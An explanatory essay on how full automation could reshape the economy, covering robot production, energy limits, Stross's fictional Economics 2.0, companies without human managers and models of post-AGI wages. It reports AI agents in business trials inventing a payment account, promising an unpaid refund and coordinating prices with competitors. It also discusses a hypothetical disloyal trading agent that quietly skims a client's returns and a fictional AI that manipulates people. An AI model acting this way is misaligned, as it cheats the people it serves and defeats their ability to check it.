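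To show that such work can succeed, Denain and Ho point out that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space. A rocket first did so 41 years later, but nobody could have predicted that delay from his equation. Likewise, a calculation that a payback time of ten days is possible doesn't show how long it would take to achieve.

### How many robots factories make now

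Real robot production grows much more slowly than Binder's ideal economy. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated output in 2025 and its recent growth:

| Type of robot | Produced in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
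| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. The number of humanoids is growing fastest, but from almost nothing, and most buyers want them for research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work. Robotic arms are the best guide to how factories adopt robots that do useful work, and their numbers have grown slowly for decades.

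A robot that could do most manual jobs would attract far more money. To see how quickly production might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at wartime industry. US output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. The country also built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in four years. If robots got a similar boost, production of established types could double every 10 to 16 months.

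That is close to Binder's figure, but wartime governments achieved it by taking workers and factories from other industries. The US economy as a whole grew by about 19 percent in 1942, its fastest year of the war, and at that rate it would have taken four years to double. An industrial explosion can't rely on diverting resources for long, because after the first few doublings there is little left to divert.

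Gears are likely to run short first. An electric motor spins quickly but weakly, so each joint of a robot needs a precision reducer, a set of gears that trades speed for strength. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. Manufacturers make about three million a year of the type used in hips and thighs, and each robot needs six of those, so world production would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful by comparison.

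More factories could produce more gears, since making gears requires neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chip-making. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. The higher figure would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. If each robot could replace four workers, a year's output of 10 million could replace 40 million workers, a little over 1 percent of the world's workforce.

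Binder expects robot production to rise from nearly zero to tens of millions within a few years of full automation. This forecast differs less from Denain and Rivière's than it appears to, because they assume that people still build and run the factories, and they leave out any help from the new robots. Their figures are a better guide to the first few years, but provide no evidence about an economy in which robots build most of the robots, since no such economy has existed.

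### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use the products. The last step is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost forty years, until they rearranged their buildings and retrained their staff to suit it. Where mistakes can kill people, companies also need evidence that an AI system is safe, which takes time to collect.

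Binder answers that slow adoption would only delay the explosion. Nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he says, so a few more years make little difference. He expects such systems to spread the way skilled immigrants enter a workforce, without every employer having to redesign its business, and notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer. If displaced workers can do the remaining human tasks, those tasks would not soon limit growth either. With people still needed for one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

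His comparison with skilled workers is only partly convincing. An experienced miner has learned the job in mines, but no AI system has ever run a mine, and one might need years of supervised practice before anyone trusted it with explosives. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of electricity is also imperfect. Owners had to adapt existing factories, while an automated company could build new ones without keeping old working practices, though it would still need land, permits and grid connections.

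Even a forty-year delay would be consistent with the scenario's claim that the change takes decades rather than thousands of years. But it would matter greatly to people alive now, who would have more time to pass laws, save money and anticipate problems. Binder thinks governments could slow the build-out but hardly stop it, since any country that allowed the robots would become much richer than those that didn't.

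His whole argument depends on full automation. He says that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation will not happen, and that this is a claim about technology. He is mostly right, but this means his calculation does not show how likely an explosion is. A reader who reposted Fin Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, made this objection. Erdil and Besiroglu give a similar warning about explosive growth in general, because nobody has tested the models behind it under the conditions they describe.

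### Limits from heat and sunlight

Energy use can double surprisingly few times before it reaches physical limits. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts human energy use at about 633 exajoules a year, which is equivalent to a constant 20 terawatts. The table counts doublings from that level.

| Ceiling | Power in terawatts | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 1 °C, before feedbacks | 1,900 | 7 |
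| Binder's solar panels cover all land | 6,000 | 8 |
| All the sunlight that the Earth absorbs | 120,000 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^14 | 44 |

Fuel would last much longer than the climate. Seawater contains so much deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could power fusion reactors, that it would last for about 34 doublings. But nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth has to become warmer to radiate more heat into space. If P is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs and T₀ is the temperature at which it now radiates, about 255 kelvins, the extra heat that raises this to T is

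D = P × ((T/T₀)⁴ − 1)

Warming the Earth by 1 °C takes 1,900 terawatts, about 95 times present energy use. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 3.7 watts per square metre, about the same heating effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Melting ice and extra water vapour would then bring the warming closer to 3 °C. Nachtrieb and Smith set their limit at the boiling point of water, which is reached after 13 or 14 doublings, long after farming would have failed.

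Solar power on the ground avoids part of the problem because its energy comes from sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, whereas fusion and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Panels in a desert still warm the planet, though, because they absorb more sunlight than the sand they cover. Pale sand reflects perhaps 40 percent of the light and a dark panel about 10 percent, so the panel adds at least as much heat as the electricity it produces. Covering all the land with panels would also leave nowhere to grow food.

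More efficient machines could raise the limit, but more in some industries than in others. The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the chemical minimum of energy, so metal production could roughly double once more with no extra power. Conventional chips could become about a thousand times more energy-efficient, which would allow ten doublings of computing with no extra power.

At Binder's pace, with four years for the first doubling, two for the second and one for each after that, energy use would reach the 1 °C ceiling about 11 years after full automation. Machines that didn't need farmland or a mild climate could keep doubling for longer, but they would run out of sunlight on Earth after 13 doublings. At least 31 of the 44 doublings would therefore have to happen in space, or about 37 if energy use on Earth stays within the 1 °C ceiling. Binder's tables are little help in estimating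 how long those would take, because there is no industry on the Moon or Mercury to measure.

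## Markets too fast and complex for people to take part in

If automated industry doubled every year or two, it would require decisions about what to build, whom to buy from and what to pay far more often than managers make them now. In *Accelerando*, machines take over these decisions from human traders and managers decades before they threaten the Earth.

### Economics 2.0

In the novel, around the middle of the century, new minds near the Sun invent Economics 2.0, which allocates resources far more efficiently than money and markets do. Each company or group mind that joins makes the system more useful to the others, so it soon replaces the old market. Amber's small kingdom near Jupiter joins late and ends up poor.

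The novel gives few details of how the system works, but it seems to replace money with contracts based on what each party wants and how much they would value the experience of getting it. A leaflet for new arrivals at Saturn warns that taking part requires "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". Amber's son Sirhan explains that the surgery replaces a person's stream of consciousness with a log of bids and requests between software agents.

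People who refuse the surgery live in a society richer than any before it, but Stross calls it a "poverty-stricken backwater" compared with its neighbours. Their relative poverty matters whenever they and their neighbours want the same thing. When Amber's starship returns, nobody will supply it with laser power on credit. If people's income rises tenfold while the machines' rises a thousandfold, people can buy far more of anything that gets cheaper, but they will lose almost every auction for land, energy or metal.

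Better allocation alone probably couldn't open a thousandfold gap. The economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated in 2009 that if China had allocated capital and labour among its factories as well as the United States did, its manufacturing productivity would have risen by 30 to 50 percent. That gain is large, but it would come only once. A thousandfold gap would require one group to grow faster than the other for many years.

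### Companies as slow AIs

The novel's machines enter the economy through company law. "We give our AIs corporations to make them legal entities," Amber says. Her father, Manfred, starts the process with a web of companies that own and direct one another. The web grows to more than 16,000 companies, which together work out how to allocate resources, much as a central planner would. By the 2070s, conscious, self-directing companies have bought up the debts of Amber's other self and sent bailiffs after her.

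In *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk at a hacker congress in Leipzig in December 2017, Stross argued that companies are already AIs, but slow ones. According to Boing Boing (2017), he thinks that companies show what happens when people build machines to pursue one kind of growth above any moral concern, and that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are really afraid of their own businesses. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025) describes his comparison of companies to the AI in a well-known thought experiment, which turns everything into paperclips because it has no other goal. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* concludes from the talk that economists should use the history of companies as a template for how machines with goals might behave.

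The comparison works well for competence. No engineer could design and build an airliner alone, but Boeing has a process for doing it that doesn't depend on any one person. The comparison works less well for control, because every step of that process passes through people who can refuse an order, resign, talk to a journalist or go to prison. A company that replaced them with software would act faster but lose the checks they provide.

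### Speed

Traders in Economics 2.0 act too quickly for people to respond, make deals too complicated for people to understand, and can legally own property and enforce contracts in their own right. The novel doesn't separate these three ways of shutting people out, but any of them could exist without the others.

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which most workers are ems, software copies of human minds that typically run about a thousand times as fast as people. If a human takes a weekend to consider an offer, an em waits more than five subjective years for the answer. A message to the far side of the Earth and back takes about a fifth of a second, which feels like over three minutes to an em, so Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities. Because ems think like the people they were copied from, a human could understand an em's contract but still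 respond far too late to sign it.

Some stock price movements are already too fast for people to react to. Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for what they called ultrafast extreme events. They counted a crash when a price fell at least ten times in a row without rising, by more than 0.8 percent in total, in less than 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day. The events became much more common at durations below about a second, and the distribution of their sizes changed. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to notice a threat to the king. Johnson's team concluded in 2013 that at these speeds the market had become a separate system in which machines mostly react to other machines.

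The price records do not identify the traders, so the study inferred this from timing alone. Anton Golub and two colleagues examined similar events and blamed market rules that let one large order sweep through all the offers on an exchange, regardless of better prices elsewhere. Such an order could cause a crash without any contest between machines. The price movements were also so small and brief that few savers would have noticed them.

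The most famous fast crash, on 6 May 2010, was much larger. US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a warning about what could happen if AI agents traded throughout the economy. People were too slow to step in by hand at the worst moment, but they had already written a rule that automatically paused trading on the futures exchange for five seconds. Prices began to recover after the pause, and people at the exchanges later decided to cancel thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

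Most management also happens more slowly. A factory takes months to build even in an industrial explosion, so a person who needs a week to approve its design adds little delay. Speed would shut people out of trading and scheduling well before it shut them out of large investments.

### Complexity

Finance has already produced contracts that no buyer could read. In 2009 Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England estimated that an investor would need to study more than a billion pages to fully understand a "CDO-squared", a bundle of bundles of loans. At a page a minute without sleep, that would take about 2,100 years. Investors relied on agency ratings instead, and lost heavily when the ratings proved wrong.

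Because of prices, people usually don't have to study a market to take part in it. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in 1945 that when tin becomes scarce, its users economise because it costs more, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. People could therefore still shop, save and even run small businesses in a very complicated economy if it still posted prices in money.

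Economics 2.0 is harder to live with because it does away with the common price. Sirhan says an unaugmented human can't even know how to invest in it, and the Saturn leaflet lists contracts with its members as legal but stupid. Aineko, who is much cleverer than the refugees, doesn't trust those contracts either. The system is also easy to attack. When Amber releases an alien confidence trickster into it, Aineko predicts a bubble and a crash within twelve hours, and by the next decade its members are rewriting it to survive.

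### Companies without human managers

In Stross's story, legal standing exposes Manfred's companies to attack as well as protecting them. Somebody automates lawsuits against them, and a new one arrives every sixteen seconds. A week of this would bring about 38,000 cases. State courts take in well over ten million civil cases a year, so their load that week would rise by less than a fifth, too little to "saturate every court in the United States", as Manfred fears it would. His wife's lawyer has a simpler method, a court order that freezes the assets of everything Manfred controls, whoever the directors are. This lets a slow human institution stop a fast automated one, at least for a while.

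Real company law would forbid much of Manfred's web. Delaware, where many large US companies have their legal home, requires every director of a corporation to be human, and the United Kingdom requires at least one human director. But other companies can own and manage a limited liability company, a more flexible type of US business. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that someone could set up such a company, write an agreement that lets software make all its decisions, and then leave it with no human members. A model law that many states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern thinks the founding agreement can override that rule. Other lawyers disagree, and no leading court has settled the question.

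Some states have deliberately given software a legal role in running companies. Wyoming passed a law in 2021 for decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which run on rules stored in a blockchain. The law lets a DAO register as a company "algorithmically managed" by its software, but the DAO needs a registered agent in the state and dissolves if it does nothing for a year. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, but these would not obviously stop an AI from making every decision for a company whose paperwork names a human.

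A firm can also operate without legal standing. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a ride-sharing app that takes payment in bitcoin and pays a small bounty to anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but it would have to arrest the drivers and passengers to stop the service. But in 2023 a US federal judge ruled that the Ooki DAO, a trading service that claimed to have no one in charge, was a "person" that regulators could sue, and ordered it to shut down. Drivers also need to convert their earnings into money they can pay rent with, and US banks have to identify a human in charge before opening a company account. An unregistered firm would find it far easier to sell software than to buy land or steel.

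As of 2026, the law lets machines make decisions inside companies but still requires a person to answer for the result. That person's role may be a formal one that involves very little choice. For example, a director who signs whatever the software proposes is legally responsible but does not manage the company.

### An economy with no customers

If machines do the trading, it isn't obvious who buys what they make. Alexander, a psychiatrist, suggested in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on Hanson's *The Age of Em*, that eventually nobody outside the machine economy would need to. He called this an "ascended economy". Readers doubted it, and he defended the idea in a longer post, *Ascended Economy?*

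His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to help humanity, the workers want to feed their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the batteries power a car that takes a child to soccer practice. The company then replaces its inventor, staff and chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the company sells batteries only for trucks that carry materials between other automated companies. If every firm did the same, the economy could keep growing, and even spread to other planets, without serving any purpose outside itself.

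More than 40 percent of what US industries produce already goes to other businesses as inputs. But every supply chain still ends with somebody who wants the product for its own sake. Marszalski notes that schools of economics from mercantilism to Marxism have all assumed that an economy exists to meet human needs.

In Alexander's simplest loop, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to produce steel. If a robot takes one tonne of steel to make and digs enough ore for three tonnes before it wears out, it supplies the steel for three more robots. The loop keeps going as long as each robot supplies enough steel for at least one more, even if no consumer buys anything. Binder's calculations for US industry also suggest that an economy can run without consumers, since his model economy grows fastest when consumption is zero.

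Ownership is a more serious obstacle. Somebody owns the two extra tonnes of steel and could sell them to buy a yacht. Alexander raises this objection himself. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and people put up the original money, so humans should remain the "stockholders of last resort". A commenter called Graeme added that even if almost everyone became economically irrelevant, a few million extremely rich owners would still want things.

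Alexander thinks a loop could form by accident, and he mentions two pricing programs that pushed a book about fly genetics above $20 million on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival's set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Each round multiplied the price by 1.268, so 52 rounds would take a $100 book to about $23 million. Nobody bought the book, and the price collapsed after people noticed. An accidental loop that used up steel would cost its owners money, so they would have a stronger reason to stop it than the booksellers had.

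He also suggests that purposes could drift. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the final customer, each serving the next slightly wrongly, the mine could end up doing something nobody wants. If each layer got 99 percent of its customer's wishes right, and the errors simply compounded, the mine would meet only 37 percent of the final customer's wishes. But customers who get the wrong product stop paying, which corrects errors at every layer, so purposes would drift only if many buyers couldn't tell what they were getting.

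A loop that someone creates on purpose is much more plausible. Alexander imagines a rich donor who founds an automated charity to support mathematics and gives it 0.1 percent of the economy. He expects such entities to stay weak because they have so little money. But their share could grow if they reinvested everything while human owners spent part of their income. Binder's doubling times are 14 months with full reinvestment and 26 months with nearly half of output consumed. At those rates, a sector that started with 0.1 percent of the economy would have 1.5 percent after ten years, 19 percent after twenty, and more than half after about 25.

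Such a loop could persist without an owner who wants anything if its founder gave it a rule to reinvest and nobody could later change the rule. Governments have faced a milder version of this problem with charitable foundations, which have no owners and can outlive their founders by centuries. US law makes private foundations spend about 5 percent of their assets each year, partly to stop them from accumulating wealth. A similar rule, or a tax, would slow an ascended company if a government could still enforce it.

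Software that nobody controls has also been less common than its promoters hoped. Alexander's example of a leaderless fund was The DAO, which ran on the Ethereum blockchain. A few weeks after his post, an attacker exploited an error in its code and took about $50 million worth of its currency. The fund had no managers, but people still owned the computers it ran on, and most Ethereum users agreed to adopt new software that returned the money.

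Alexander himself doesn't expect an ascended economy. He thinks a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before companies had time to build one.

### What AI agents do in business so far

Small trials suggest that AI is learning to run a business but still makes odd mistakes. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude run a shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people moved the goods. It also gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, sold metal cubes for less than it paid, and told customers to send money to an account it had made up. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Newer models mostly made a profit in a second round later that year, although staff could still talk them into bad deals. These were tiny shops with friendly customers, so they are weak evidence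 of how well AI would run a company in a competitive market.

In February 2026 Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated vending business and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It earned more than any earlier model in the test, but it also promised a customer a refund that it didn't pay and coordinated prices with competing agents. It may have treated the exercise as a game, but a human manager who did these things could face a lawsuit or prosecution.

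In 2025, Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which 100 AI agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first reasonable offer, which gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage from replying quickly as from offering better quality. If this carried over to real markets, sellers would compete on speed even when buyers were in no hurry.

Tomašev and his colleagues, nearly all of them at Google DeepMind, think a large economy of AI agents is likely to emerge by default. They classify such economies by whether somebody designed them and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily a crisis in one can spread to the human economy. In one example, two people's assistants compete for the same holiday accommodation. One assistant gives way in return for a payment in an agents' currency, then later spends it on something its user wants more.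 Agents could make thousands of such deals before a person noticed the first, so the researchers argue that designers must set limits in advance. A separate currency might contain a crash, but people would want to exchange it for ordinary money, and every exchange would give the crash a way to spread. No single company can keep the two economies apart, because permeability depends on what everyone does.

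### Letting an agent trade for you

Most people already make money from markets they don't understand. A saver with an index fund owns a small part of hundreds of companies, pays low fees, and benefits from prices that professional traders and their machines set. She doesn't need to react in a millisecond or read a billion pages. On this view, machines could run every market on Earth and still serve people, as better brokers than they have now.

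This is the best objection to the claim that fast and complex markets must exclude people, and it refutes the simple version of that claim. But the saver is safe because she can check her broker. An index fund publishes its holdings, an independent custodian holds the shares, and anyone can compare the fund's return with the index. She can also sell her shares.

Bernard Madoff's clients lacked those protections. For years his own firm wrote the statements that showed them steady gains. A rival analyst, Harry Markopolos, repeatedly told regulators that the gains were impossible, partly because Madoff's supposed strategy would have needed more options than the market contained. The fraud collapsed in December 2008, when clients asked for more cash than he had. Their statements then showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed.

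An AI agent could be disloyal in ways that are much harder to notice. If an honest agent would double its client's money every 12 months, a dishonest one could take just enough to stretch that to 13. After ten years the client has 600 times the original sum and feels rich. An honest agent would have delivered 1,024 times, so the client has lost about 40 percent. The client can find this out only by comparing results with somebody whose agent is honest.

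It also isn't enough for an AI assistant to be loyal to its user, because it has to be capable as well. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which the more capable of two assistants tended to negotiate the better deal for its user. Someone with a cheap assistant could lose a little in each of thousands of transactions a day to people who can afford a better one.

People could ask one AI to check another's work, which is often easier than doing the work. This helps most when the checker gains nothing by staying quiet about problems and the two systems come from different companies, since two copies of the same model might miss the same errors. Clients can also insist on simple tests, such as regularly withdrawing money and spending it on something real. All of these methods need honest records and somewhere else to take the money, so delegation is safe only while people can still check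 their agents and replace them.

The refugees at Saturn delegate too. Human-designed expert systems used to run their city, but did it poorly, so the city now relies on the cat Aineko, which the leaflet describes as an intelligence that "chooses to associate" with humans. According to Stross's later account, the cat is manipulating them, and nobody there is clever enough to audit it.

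## Whether human wages would survive

People could leave all the trading and management to machines and still live well if their work paid enough. So far machines have mostly made labour worth more, though David Ricardo worried in 1821 that they might make it worth less. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, notes that the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. But those machines took over only some tasks. The smart-matter scenario assumes machines that can do every task, and economists disagree about whether wages would then stay above subsistence.

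### Comparative advantage

Ricardo also worked out the principle that optimists about automation rely on most. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, as long as it is better by different amounts. Suppose a machine and a person can both design parts and repair equipment:

| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
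| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is a hundred times better at designing and ten times better at repairing. But it gives up five designs for every repair it does, while the person gives up only half a design. If they trade at three designs per repair, the person spends an hour on two repairs and gets six designs for them, when she could have made only one herself in that time. The machine gets two repairs for six designs instead of giving up ten. Any rate between half a design and five designs per repair would leave both better off.

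Such a price exists whenever the two parties' costs differ, however good the machine is, but the person may not be able to live on it. Suppose her food and housing cost 20 designs a day. At three designs per repair, she earns 48 for eight hours of work. Then an upgrade lets the machine do 100 repairs an hour. A repair now takes it as long as a design, so its owner won't pay more than one design for a repair. She still has a comparative advantage in repairs and still earns more by trading than by making designs herself, but she gets at most 16 designs a day, which doesn't cover her food and housing. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the same point about the real economy, where people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks at a fraction of their present pay.

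### Leontief's horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. For most of the nineteenth century, new machines made horses more useful. Railways carried goods between cities, and horses hauled them to and from the stations. Cars, lorries and tractors then replaced horses, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

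Horses hadn't become any worse at pulling. Smith points out that their feed even got cheaper, but owners found better uses for the expensive city land that stables took up and the time people spent looking after horses.

The analogy between workers and horses fails in several ways. Horses owned nothing and their owners decided how many to breed, whereas people have savings and votes and can train for a different job. However, savings and votes help people cope with low wages more than they keep wages up, and retraining is little use if machines can do the new job too. Several million horses live in the United States today, most of them kept for riding, showing and racing. Some demand for horses therefore outlasted their use as a source of power, which is mildly encouraging for people whose customers want a human.

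### A field of food or a field of solar panels

Smith's explanation of what happened to horses suggests looking at what people and AI systems would compete for. Both need energy, and both can get it from land. The educational project 2000m2, in *The world in a field*, divides the world's 1.6 billion hectares of arable land by its population and gets about 2,000 square metres each. That is enough to feed one person, with some left over for crops such as cotton. Covered with solar panels, the same field would yield

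2,000 m² × 200 W/m² × 0.20 = 80,000 watts.

The 200 watts per square metre is a round figure for average sunlight on the ground, allowing for nights and clouds. Deserts can get more than 250, and Britain gets about 110. The 20 percent matches Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, which estimates that the world's solar panels absorb about 1,200 gigawatts of sunlight and deliver 240 gigawatts of electricity. If an AI system needs a kilowatt to do one person's job, the field could run 80 of them.

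That kilowatt is by far the least certain input:

| Assumption about one AI worker | Power it needs | AI workers per field |
|---|---|---|
| As efficient as a human brain | 20 watts | 4,000 |
| 10^15 operations per second on an Nvidia B200 | 220 watts | 360 |
| Round figure used above | 1 kilowatt | 80 |
| 10^17 operations per second on an Nvidia B200 | 22 kilowatts | about 4 |
| A thousand Nvidia H100s | 700 kilowatts | a ninth of one |

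The last row comes from *How to Feed the AIs*, by the engineer Casey Handmer, who also assumed 10^17 operations per second but much slower chips. On his figures, a field would do better growing food for a person. The table ignores cooling and the fact that an AI worker doesn't sleep.

The figures for land vary much less. Arable land per person was 4,000 square metres in 1961 and will be about 1,500 by 2050, according to a brochure by 2000m2, and people who eat meat and dairy also rely on pasture. Solar farms need gaps between their panels. Patel (2026), in *The desert may be worth more than farmland once you price compute*, repeats Handmer's estimate that ten acres can supply one megawatt of chips. That is 25 watts per square metre instead of 40, so the field would run about 50 AI workers at a kilowatt each.

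An AI worker that draws a kilowatt needs only 25 square metres of solar panels, an eightieth of the 2,000 square metres that feed a person. Food could then become too expensive for human workers. If the hardware that replaces one office worker costs $15,000, the earlier figure, and lasts five years, an employer would pay a person no more than about $3,000 a year for the same work, plus the cost of the machine's electricity. American cropland rents for about $160 an acre, or 4 cents per square metre a year, so the land behind one person's food costs about $80 a year. If the rent rose to $1.50 per square metre, that land would cost $3,000 a year, the whole wage.

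The same rise would add less than $40 a year to the AI worker's running costs. A solar farm could cover the higher rent by charging less than half a cent more per kilowatt-hour, which hardly matters to someone who has spent thousands of dollars on chips. Rents could therefore rise almost fortyfold before the machines' owners had much reason to use less land.

There is plenty of other land, so rents haven't risen like this. Science Feedback's *Will solar panels overrun farmland?* reports that solar panels still take up a small fraction of the land that farming does. Generating all the electricity the world now uses would take about 90,000 square kilometres of panels, less than 1 percent of the arable area, and builders could put most of them in deserts. Electricity use would have to double seven or eight times before the panels covered as much land as the world's crops do. An automated economy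 that doubled every year or two could reach that point in about fifteen years.

People might also learn to make food without farmland. A human body runs on about 100 watts of food energy. If factories could turn electricity into food at 10 percent efficiency, feeding one person would take a kilowatt, the same as running one AI worker in the example, though the person would still need somewhere to live.

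### Models with falling or capped wages

Economists have built general models of the same competition. The four below all assume that employers pay each worker what their work adds to output, and differ mainly in what else the economy needs.

In the oldest of them, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, treats machine workers as extra labour:

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

L is the number of workers of both kinds, K is ordinary capital and M is ordinary computers. The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. While machine workers cost too much to compete with people, wages rise as the economy grows. Once machine workers become affordable, investors keep buying them until one more would only just pay for itself, and from then on wages follow the price of computers. Hanson assumes this price halves every two years. At that rate,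 a wage ten times the subsistence level would fall to that level in less than seven years, even as the economy grew ten times as fast as before.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. Labour stays scarce, and well paid, as long as

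K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K/L is capital per worker and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. At the model's starting value of 4.6 for K/L, the condition fails when machines can do 82 percent of tasks. So many people then crowd into the other 18 percent that some have to go back to competing with machines, and everyone's pay falls to the machines' level. Investors can postpone this by building more capital, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

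| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise a little, then collapse before the last task is automated |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then few | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

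With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages in a collapse fall to a little over a third of their starting level. The economist Philip Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, objects that this level is arbitrary because it depends on which parameter they hold fixed as machines become better substitutes for people. He says Korinek agreed that there was no particular reason for their choice. The timing and direction of the changes are therefore more informative than the size of the fall.

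Two of Korinek and Suh's extensions have opposite effects on wages. If automated research keeps improving technology, wages can rise again even after full automation. But if a tenth of output depends on minerals or another resource in fixed supply, wages peak after about ten years and eventually collapse, even under business as usual. Korinek and Suh expect both effects but don't combine them in one model.

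### A wage tied to the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more cheerful result about wages and a gloomier one about workers' importance. In his model, a worker whose job AI can fully do earns

wage = A × C

where C is the computing power needed to replace the worker and A is what a unit of computing power adds to output. The repair example shows why. One person is tiny beside a whole machine economy, so the price of a repair settles at the machine's own cost of five designs. The person earns ten designs an hour, exactly what the machine would have lost by doing the two repairs itself.

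Restrepo explains that machines would take over at least part of all essential, or "bottleneck", work, such as producing energy and food. The supply of human labour is fixed, so any essential work that only people did would soon hold back everything else. This differs from what a follower of Ricardo might expect, which is that machines would specialise and leave whole kinds of essential work to people. People may keep some "supplementary" work that growth doesn't depend on, perhaps hospitality or live performance, but they can't earn more than A × C for it, because above that wage employers would use machines.

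Wages stop growing while computing keeps increasing, so labour's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites a limit of 10^54 operations per second for all the computers humanity might ever build. Eight billion human brains, each performing 10^18 operations per second, would provide less than one part in 10^26 of that.

In Restrepo's model, average wages end up at least as high as before AGI. He proves this by imagining a zone without AI where a small group of workers produce as they used to. If the market already uses everyone as productively as possible, moving the group into the zone can't raise total output. The group must therefore already add at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it, and their pay reflects that. Particular workers can still lose badly, such as when AI becomes able to do the last task that made their skill scarce. The proof also assumes that labour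 and computing are the only scarce inputs. It fails if workers in the zone need farmland that a data centre can outbid them for. Wages and land rents together would still rise, but much of that income could go to landowners.

The formula for the wage gives wildly different amounts depending on how much computing a brain does. Spreading $15,000 over five years for each 10^15 operations per second gives these rough caps on pay for office work at present hardware prices:

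| Operations per second needed to replace a worker | Cap on yearly pay |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | $3,000 |
| 10^16 | $30,000 |
| 10^18 | $3 million |

The lowest cap is above the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day but far below what it costs to live in a rich country. If the cap fell with chip prices, as in Hanson's model, even a cap of $3 million would shrink to $3,000 in 20 years. In Restrepo's model the cap doesn't fall, because nothing else runs short as the stock of computers grows, so each unit of computing keeps its value.

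### Why land matters more than it seems to

Something does run short in the argument of Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He adds land to the production function:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

W is land, or anything else essential that investment can't increase. Its fixed supply seems at first to matter little. If c is 0.1, and the number of workers (nearly all of them machines) and the amount of capital both grow a thousandfold, wages fall by half. Technology only has to become twice as productive to offset that.

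But land rents rise about 500-fold in the same calculation, so an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before. General improvements in technology don't help, since they raise wages and rents in the same proportion. Only inventions that let people live on less land, such as factory-made food, would help. A worker could therefore earn more and more by the usual measures and still be unable to afford food that takes a field to grow.

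Barnett accepts that innovation may keep wages rising for years after AGI arrives, but he doesn't think it can do so forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, adding machine workers will lower wages again, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution. Hunger kept wages from staying below human subsistence for long then, but with machine workers, wages can keep falling until they barely cover a machine's energy.

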